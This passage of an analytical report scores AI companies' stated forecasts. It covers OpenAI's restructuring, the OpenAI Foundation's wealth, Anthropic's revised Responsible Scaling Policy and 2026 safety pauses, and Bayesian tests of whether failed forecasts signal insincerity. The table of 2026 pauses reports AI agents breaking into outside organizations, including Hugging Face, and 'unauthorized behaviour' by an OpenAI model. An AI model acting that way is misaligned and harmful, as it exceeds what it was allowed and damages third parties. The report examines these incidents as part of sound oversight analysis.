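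OpenAI's forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the company tied its funding to a restructuring and then cited the funding as the reason to restructure. The scorer should therefore judge the reason as it stood just before the company signed, when it could still choose freely. For OpenAI that was the summer or early autumn of 2024, and no public statement from then cites investors' demands as the reason for a particular structure.

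The terms could also have distorted OpenAI's judgement on other questions. Once $26.6 billion depended on completing a restructuring, the board had a strong incentive to finish one on whatever conditions the attorneys general would accept. The attorneys general obtained changes during those months, which suggests that OpenAI's hurry gave them some power over it.

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic raised even more money in 2026 with its own arrangement for protecting its mission. It is a PBC whose Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of its seven directors, while the founders effectively choose the other three (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

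Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November it raised about $91.6 billion more in its initial public offering and $26 billion in a simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total, about $183 billion in six months, is more than OpenAI has raised since its restructuring. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) gives a lower total for November because it was written before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. It also reports that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

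Anthropic's fundraising is strong evidence against the claim that investors won't put in money while a body with a public mission chooses most of the board. But investors were keener on AI in 2026 than in 2024, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have raised as much two years earlier. Anthropic also grew fast that year, and investors may put up with unusual governance from a company they expect to do well. The trust's power is also less secure than it looks, because the seven founders, acting together, and a majority of the voting shareholders can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over a safety decision, founders and employees could side against the trust and "neutralize their control rights". Employees have a financial reason to do so, since their shares are worth an estimated $232 billion.

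Anthropic never capped its investors' profits, so the comparison is not evidence that capped shares could raise this much. If anything, it supports OpenAI's weak claim, because the company that raised the most has ordinary shares. No leading AI developer has tested the question directly by selling capped shares to the public.

Anthropic's own arrangement has not yet faced its harder test. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) notes that the company will spend its first years as a listed company asking shareholders to be patient while it burns billions of dollars. Investors can easily accept a trust that costs them nothing, but they may feel differently the first time it delays a profitable model.

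### The Foundation's money

In October 2025, Taylor said the nonprofit would have "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which shows that it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides that into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares.

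Later rounds have reduced the Foundation's percentage stake but raised its value. Investors who put $122 billion into a company worth $730 billion beforehand receive 14.3% of it, which would reduce a 26% stake to about 22%. At November's reported valuation, 22% would be worth about $275 billion. This is a rough estimate, because shares issued to staff will have reduced the percentage further.

The Foundation can't spend shares, though, and its spending so far has been small.

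| Period | Grants and commitments |
|---|---|
| 2025 | About $41 million to more than 200 organizations |
| Early 2026 | $9.5 million in a second wave, and another $50 million committed to the same fund |
| March 2026 | A plan to invest at least $1 billion over the next year |
| By December 2026 | $1 billion of grants approved in eight months, with several hundred million dollars paid out |

The 2025 grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets at the end of the year, a harsh comparison because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months. OpenAI announced the $1 billion plan in March 2026, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the Foundation had approved the whole sum by early December, about four months ahead of schedule. This smaller forecast is "borne out" if approving a grant counts as investing, but "undecided" until March 2027 if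 the Foundation must have paid out the money.

American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for a foundation with $167 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it counts as a public charity, which faces looser rules. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies after the restructuring, and discusses what would follow if it didn't. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion that Taylor announced for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The prediction that the Foundation would have resources is scored "borne out", while the prediction that it would give them away is "undecided".

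An OpenAI advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that the company significantly increase the resources it gave its nonprofit and consult communities about AI's effects on them, according to Fortune (2026). Other charities worry about whose interests the Foundation will serve. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the attorneys general approved the restructuring with oversight conditions while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, yet the Foundation is supposed to stop OpenAI when the mission requires it, even if the price falls.

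### The argument over the lost profit caps

OpenAI's first argument for removing the caps is that the industry has changed. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI project might dominate, which no longer seemed likely. If many companies share the profits, none will earn enough for a cap to matter. OpenAI also argues that the Foundation now owns a stake that grows whenever the company's value does, and a warrant that gives it more if the company does extraordinarily well. Under the old structure, the Foundation would have had to wait, perhaps for decades, for profits to exceed the caps.

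Critics of the change argue that the caps were meant for the unlikely case in which one company captures a huge share of the world's wealth, and that in this case the nonprofit, and through it the public, has given up most of its claim. If the caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $5 trillion (an invented figure), everything above that would have gone to the nonprofit.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's 26% |
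|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 0 | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

If V is OpenAI's value and K is the total of the caps, the old structure is better for the nonprofit when V − K is greater than 0.26V. This happens when V is above about 1.35K, which here is $6.8 trillion. The calculation ignores the warrant, which would narrow the gap between the two structures at high values, and the dilution of the Foundation's stake, which would widen it.

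Whether the trade was good for the nonprofit depends on the odds of extreme success. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $20 trillion. The caps are then worth more to the nonprofit on average if the chance of $20 trillion is above about 2.6%. People who believe what OpenAI has long said about AGI would put the chance well above that.

This creates a difficulty for the company's argument. If competition makes huge profits unlikely, the caps would rarely have taken effect, and investors would have lost little by accepting them. If investors insisted on removing them, some presumably thought that huge profits were possible. OpenAI could reasonably reply that investors dislike unusual terms even when the terms are unlikely to matter, because unusual shares are hard to price and harder to sell on a stock exchange. The phrase "less structural bespokeness" may have meant little more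 than this. If so, OpenAI would have removed the caps for convenience, although it had introduced them as the way to ensure that most of the value it created benefited everyone.

The caps may have become a real limit for the earliest investors. At a $500 billion valuation, a stake bought when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion would have been worth more than 100 times its original price, before allowing for dilution. OpenAI could have raised the caps instead of removing them, or replaced them with a tax-like share of profits above a threshold, paid to the nonprofit. The warrant is a mild version of the second option, and its terms will determine how much of the public's claim survives. The Foundation will not know what the warrant is worth until 2040.

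## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which included a promise to pause development under certain conditions. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that keeps this promise only in two special cases.

### The if-then rules of 2023

If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but leaving ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

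According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could rewrite it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal view, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

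The company had already changed the rules three times.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pause; allows six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to design the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
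| 3.0 | February 2026 | Withdraws the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits some small breaches in the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests. Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by arguing that insiders added little to the risks in question. That may be right, but the company changed the rule in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model, which brought the rule into effect.

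### Anthropic grades its own hopes

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it listed what it had hoped the policy would achieve and judged which hopes had come true. Few companies do this. The scorer's verdicts mostly agree with Anthropic's.

| Hope in 2023 | Anthropic's judgement, February 2026 | Verdict, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy will push Anthropic to build safeguards sooner | It did | Borne out |
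| Rivals will adopt similar policies | They did | Borne out |
| Such policies will shape laws | They have begun to | Borne out |
| Thresholds will create agreement about the risks | They did not, with small exceptions | Contradicted |
| Governments will help with safeguards by the time models need them | Governments have moved slowly | Contradicted |

The evidence for the first hope is the set of filters that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can see the filters, but nobody can observe when Anthropic would have built them without the policy.

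On the second hope, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to doing the same. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Rivals had therefore copied the promise to pause as well as the testing, at least on paper. Anthropic evidently did not trust them to keep that promise, and its own policy has not included an unconditional one since February.

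Lawmakers borrowed less of the 2023 policy. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act draw on these frameworks, but Anthropic describes them as requiring published plans, which were the easier part of that policy. A company can comply with a plan that never requires it to pause.

The fourth hope failed because every if-then rule depends on somebody being able to tell whether the "if" has happened. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial with people working in a laboratory, but by the time such studies finish, stronger models are already available. Research ability was also hard to assess. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus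 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

### The reason for version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons in the announcement: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to build the highest-level safeguards alone. To support the last, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, according to which security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

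Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that matters most for a forecast. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

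Some reporters offered other explanations. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that the company's post raised a concern that the old policy could hinder its ability to compete, but the post does not put it that way. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to news the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to let the military use Claude without restrictions. The timing proves little, because Anthropic's records date one goal in the new framework to 19 February, five days earlier, although the dispute may have begun before then. Withdrawing the promise to pause also did not give Hegseth what he wanted, since the RSP doesn't govern ordinary military use.

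In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development in two cases. One is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not. Both cases require evidence about rivals that Anthropic will seldom have.

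| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| If one leading developer stops, others will carry on | A leading developer pauses or withholds a model for safety, and a rival releases a new one meanwhile | 30 November 2026 |
| The least careful developers will then set the pace | A developer with weaker safeguards takes the lead during such a pause | End of 2027 |
| A lone pause would make the world less safe | None (counterfactual claim) | None |

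### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the change, developers began pausing work for safety reasons, though briefly and usually after something had gone wrong. In an early case, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model in July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents around the later pauses.

| 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
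|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training environments | It found that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests |
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents with its agents |
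| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The forecast that others would carry on is "borne out". Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated six weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could have used Anthropic's February argument against Anthropic. OpenAI soon rejoined the race. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, links to the site's 17 November report on the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

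The second forecast is "undecided" because, although no careless developer took the lead during these weeks, there were too few of them to test it. OpenAI's pauses are also weak evidence of what a company would do on precautionary grounds alone. A promise like Anthropic's of 2023 was supposed to take effect before any damage. OpenAI stopped because its agents had already done damage, which gives a company reasons to stop that are unrelated to its view of rivals, including lawsuits, customers and the need to find out what happened.

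The November delay is better evidence because Anthropic says nothing had gone wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei saying the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and said they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. In February, according to Semafor, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation, which has turned out to be wrong for a delay of six weeks.

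Six weeks is still a small delay given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated in November that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks of a year, which overstates its effect, Anthropic would make 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times, the progress it made in a year at the old pace.

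### Would a lone pause help anybody?

Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe, which is more cautious than saying that it would achieve nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If one stops for good and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. In this example, stopping alone would make the world less safe only if it raised the others' risks enough to outweigh that reduction.

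This result reverses only if the one developer's absence makes the others more dangerous. If the risk from each of the remaining three rose from 2% to about 2.7%, the total would be back where it started. The risk might rise because they lose access to the absent company's safety research, or because they no longer have a more careful competitor to be compared with. The disagreement is therefore about how much influence Anthropic has on its rivals. It got them to copy the 2023 policy, which suggests that the influence is real. But that influence also makes loosening a promise more harmful, because rivals can copy that too.

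The length of the pause matters as well. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a less careful rival, it can stop for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for a year. The 2023 promise had no time limit, since Anthropic would have had to wait until the safeguards were ready. The pauses of 2026 lasted for weeks or a few months, so they can't show what would happen after a long one, and the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe remains "untestable".

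### Amodei's essays and the outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down, a demand close to that of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses. He proposed three steps:

- Companies should admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's.
- Democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together.
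- The United States should seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November.

This is the clearest recent case of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others follow. It counts against the most pessimistic version of the February reason, in which rivals ignore what a careful company does. But a company gives up far less by letting in evaluators than by stopping, and the companies have not delivered all that they promised. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but found that neither company was giving evaluators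 full employee-like access, because both had trade secrets to protect. Altman's pledge implied that OpenAI would match Anthropic, and that forecast is "borne out" if the standard is what Anthropic actually did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants developers to slow down, and he proposes laws that would make them. The wait before using new models in AI research shows how the February policy works in practice. Acting alone, Anthropic waits 14 days, at most about a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for developers, according to Global News.

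### The threshold that arrived in November

The withdrawal began to matter in less than nine months. Since version 2.1, the RSP had included a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. It doesn't count cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

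Early in November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports its warning that it had not always recognized acceleration promptly. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told prospective shareholders that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company is heading.

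The policy that Anthropic gave up in February would have required it to pause unless it had adequate safeguards for this level of ability. Under the new policy, it plans ambitious research on security, AI analysis of records of all critical development work, and systematic checks of how Claude behaves. It doesn't promise to reach the level of protection that it recommends for the industry, which includes security against hackers working for the most powerful states. Anthropic delayed even though the new policy doesn't seem to have required it to, since Amodei's own account of how close the developers are makes it hard to claim clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model.

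Anthropic redefined this threshold three months after version 3.1 replaced version 3.0, which could look like an attempt to avoid reaching it. The company's later announcement that it had crossed the threshold makes that less likely. The announcement also makes it easier to score Anthropic's fifth hope from 2023, which was that by this stage it could work with governments on safeguards that no company could build alone. When Anthropic crossed the threshold, the United States had a voluntary accord with the industry and a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but no binding rule on such models.

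### Two readings of the same year

Anthropic's defenders can say that the company has acted much as it would have under a promise, and has told the public more. It could have quietly declared every threshold unmet, but it withdrew a promise it did not expect to keep, admitted passing a threshold days before selling shares, and then put off training a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Amodei's list of costly decisions, including Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. On this reading, the pledge was always conditional, and version 3.0 only made the condition explicit.

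Critics reply that voluntary restraint lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She thinks the company has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, points out that Anthropic satisfied California's law with a second, weaker framework, which has no binding rules for models used internally. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the most dangerous uses of AI, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that builds itself. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors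 that self-improvement was its competitive advantage (Techkoll).

The critics' strongest evidence is how little the new rules required of Anthropic when the threshold was reached. The strongest evidence for the defence is the November delay, which came after the company had sold its shares and so could not have helped the sale. But the delay lasts only weeks. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if AI could not be built safely, and thezvi asks how he would find that out. Without an answer, nobody can check the prediction that Anthropic would stop.

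### What would count as a miss

Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause with weaker promises that are easier to score, involving two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out dated goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". A Risk Report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

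| Promise | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|
| A Risk Report every three to six months | More than six months pass between reports |
| Outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Anthropic publishes such a report and no outside reviewer assesses it |
| Openness about how dangerous its models are, even if rivals' models are as bad | A later leak, incident or audit reveals a serious risk that Anthropic knew about and left out |
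| Roadmap goals that it doesn't weaken merely because it can't meet them | Anthropic lowers or drops a goal at or near its target date without another good reason |
| An outside check, about once a year, that it follows its own procedures | No check by the spring of 2027 |

Anthropic has met some early goals. In April it replaced a goal of launching ambitious security projects because it had launched them. A harder goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own filters that found more weaknesses than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In February Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027, which is about as close as any company in these cases comes to giving a probability for a dated forecast. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, twelve weeks early. The verdict is "borne out", but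 Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

A missed prediction would be hardest to see where reports are redacted. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to need outside review. Until July, the company shared the complete reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance; it now promises them to at least 200 employees. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the RSP, accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's November study harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR has also questioned the method of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports while agreeing that the risk was low. Public disagreement from an outside reviewer who had seen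 the full text would be much better evidence than another goal that Anthropic marks as complete.

The next dated test is the start of pretraining in January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security, but not what would satisfy him. Unless Anthropic publishes that standard before training begins, neither a January start nor a longer delay can be scored as a miss.

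## What a forecast's accuracy says about whether it was believed

Even when a forecast is clearly right or wrong, that doesn't show whether the company believed it. Honest forecasters are often wrong, especially about AI, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove insincerity. A correct one doesn't prove sincerity either, because the company may have doubted the forecast and been lucky, chosen one that could hardly fail, or predicted something it could bring about itself.

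People can also believe a stated reason that did not motivate their decision. Suppose a company's leaders seek investors' money because they want to grow, and they also sincerely think that AGI will be expensive. If they cite only the expense, they believe their stated reason, but it is a rationalization. An outsider can learn a little about belief from a forecast's accuracy and almost nothing about motive.

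### One miss and a run of misses

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an opinion when new evidence arrives, shows how much a miss should count. In its odds form it reads:

odds of insincerity after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the speaker was insincere, divided by its probability if the speaker was sincere. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a 20% probability.

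In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a scorer starts with a 20% chance that a company didn't believe its forecast. Sincere speakers miss 50% of hard forecasts about AI, and insincere ones miss 60%. The gap is small because a convenient forecast can also be true. One miss multiplies the odds that the company was insincere by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises the probability from 20% to 23%.

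A run of misses can be much stronger evidence of insincerity if the errors all favour the speaker. An error favours the speaker if an accurate forecast would have made the company's decision harder to justify. Suppose 50% of sincere speakers' errors favour them, compared with 80% of insincere speakers' errors. Each favourable error then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and six independent ones multiply the odds of insincerity by 1.6⁶, or about 16.8.

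| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of insincerity (20% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| One hit | 0.8 | 17% |
| One miss | 1.2 | 23% |
| Six favourable errors, all independent | 16.8 | 81% |
| Six favourable errors with a single cause | 1.6 | 29% |

The last row matters for AI companies because a company that overestimates how fast its models will improve may be wrong about misuse, jobs and revenue at once. Those errors together are little more informative than any one of them.

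### The 258 transport projects

AI companies have made too few checkable forecasts for a statistical test of this kind, but the builders of roads and railways have made thousands. A promoter who wants a bridge must forecast its cost, and a low forecast helps get it approved. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared such forecasts with the actual costs.

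The researchers found cost data for 343 projects and dropped 85 because the data were incomplete or unreliable. The remaining 258, in 20 countries, cost about $90 billion and were completed between 1927 and 1998. For each project, the researchers compared the estimate available when the authorities decided to build with the final cost, after adjusting for inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost above the forecast |
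|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors then argued by elimination. Honest technical mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve, but most estimates were too low, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Optimism could explain the direction, but the researchers found it incredible that a whole profession would stay optimistic for that long without learning. The remaining explanation was incentives, because a low estimate gets a project started and forecasters are seldom penalized for being wrong. They concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation,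 i.e., lying", though they did not claim final proof.

Their most direct evidence of lying came from interviews that Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, had conducted with American officials, consultants and planners. Several told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a forecast's costs and raised its passenger numbers for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the real figures turned out worse, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his sample was small.

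The Channel Tunnel shows how a forecast can mislead without containing an obviously false statement. In 1987 its owner told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue that the prospectus presented the best possible outcome and let investors mistake it for the average one.

### The critics and the case for honest error

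Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the study in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argued that "error or lie" is a false choice because large projects go wrong in more complicated ways, as planners add features, designs change and contracts differ. They also argued that the sample did not represent all projects, and that researchers should measure overruns from the budget in the construction contract, which comes later and is usually more accurate.

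Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) defended the earlier starting point in their reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They wanted to know whether decision-makers were well informed, so they had to use the estimate those people had seen. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative but thought it made forecasts look better than they were, since managers of the worst projects are least likely to hand over their accounts. A later collection of 2,062 projects gave similar results. They also pointed out that 95% of the 58 Australian projects in Love's own sample had gone over budget.

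The reply is convincing about the direction of the errors but less so about their cause. In 2002 the researchers had rejected optimism as a primary cause. By 2018 Flyvbjerg and his new co-authors called delusion and deception "complementary" and emphasized the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate what their own plans will take. They denied having ever posed an either-or choice, although the 2002 paper's title ended with "Error or Lie?". Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the dispute in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the evidence for the planning fallacy also came from flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2019) complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that their critics had not answered them.

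By Bayes' rule, more projects alone could not distinguish insincere speakers from sincere optimists. The sincere speakers in the earlier example could be divided into balanced ones, whose errors favour them half the time, and optimists, whose errors favour them 80% of the time, the same rate as for insincere speakers. These probabilities are again invented.

| Type of speaker | Before | After six independent favourable errors |
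|---|---|---|
| Sincere and balanced | 60% | 8% |
| Sincere but optimistic | 20% | 46% |
| Insincere | 20% | 46% |

The run of errors almost rules out a balanced forecaster, but it leaves the optimist and the liar equally likely. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as the admissions Wachs collected. For an AI company, the equivalent would be internal messages, sworn testimony or a forecast it gave privately to investors.

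A one-sided record can arise even when nobody is biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this happens whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Suppose that many possible railways would each cost $100 million, and that honest forecasters are equally likely to estimate $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, so their estimates are right on average. If the government builds only the railways with an estimate of $100 million or less, half of those built will cost 25% more than forecast and the other half will match the forecast. The average overrun is 12.5%, and no railway comes in under budget, because the government never built the ones whose estimates were too high.

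Selection of this sort can't explain why planners admitted to changing their numbers, but it probably affects companies' stated reasons. Staff at an AI company will disagree about how fast rivals are moving or how much money the next model needs. If the people with the more alarming forecast win the argument, the company reverses its policy and publishes their forecast, but if they lose, the policy stays and outsiders don't hear about the argument. Published forecasts will therefore lean towards whatever justified a reversal, even if everyone involved was honest.

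### "I was almost right"

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors dismissed optimism as an explanation in 2002 because they expected sincere people to learn from their mistakes. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting experts' predictions about world politics, gives reason to doubt that they do. He asked experts to predict such things as the future of the Soviet Union, then interviewed them again once the outcome was known. Those who said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time. Many who were wrong said that their prediction had almost come true, or that only the timing was off.

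Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied how experts judge close calls, which are claims that history nearly went another way. In the first of two studies, experts rejected close calls that threatened their preferred account of the past. In the second, they accepted close calls that excused their own failed predictions. Experts who strongly preferred simple, settled explanations did both most often.

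In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled predictions American experts made in the 1980s. Liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained but would not change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterwards, nearly everybody felt they had been right in some way, and the conservatives took credit for driving the Soviets to transform.

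These experts had no shares to sell, though they did have reputations to protect, and they still explained their errors away. Since sincere people do this too, a company's defence of a failed forecast is weak evidence that it was lying. The scorer still has to decide whether to accept the defence.

| Defence | When to accept it |
|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | Records from the time show that the event was close, and identify what stopped it |
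| "Only the timing was off" | The event has since happened, and the decision would have made sense with the later date |
| "The conditions were never met" | The company stated the conditions before anyone knew the outcome |
| "Unlikely things happen" | The company published a probability below 100% at the time |

The timing defence needs the most care because a forecast can prove correct without justifying the decision it was used to explain. For example, Clark's remark that the misuse came later supports the warning about GPT-2 but not the decision to withhold it.

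A scorer can also test whether the company applies its defence consistently. A company that counts its own near miss as half right should do the same for its critics' near misses, and should admit that some of its successes were nearly failures. It should also be willing to repeat the forecast with a new date and agree that a second miss will count, because a forecast can't be tested if the company keeps moving the date without losing any confidence.

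### Judging when the outcome is known

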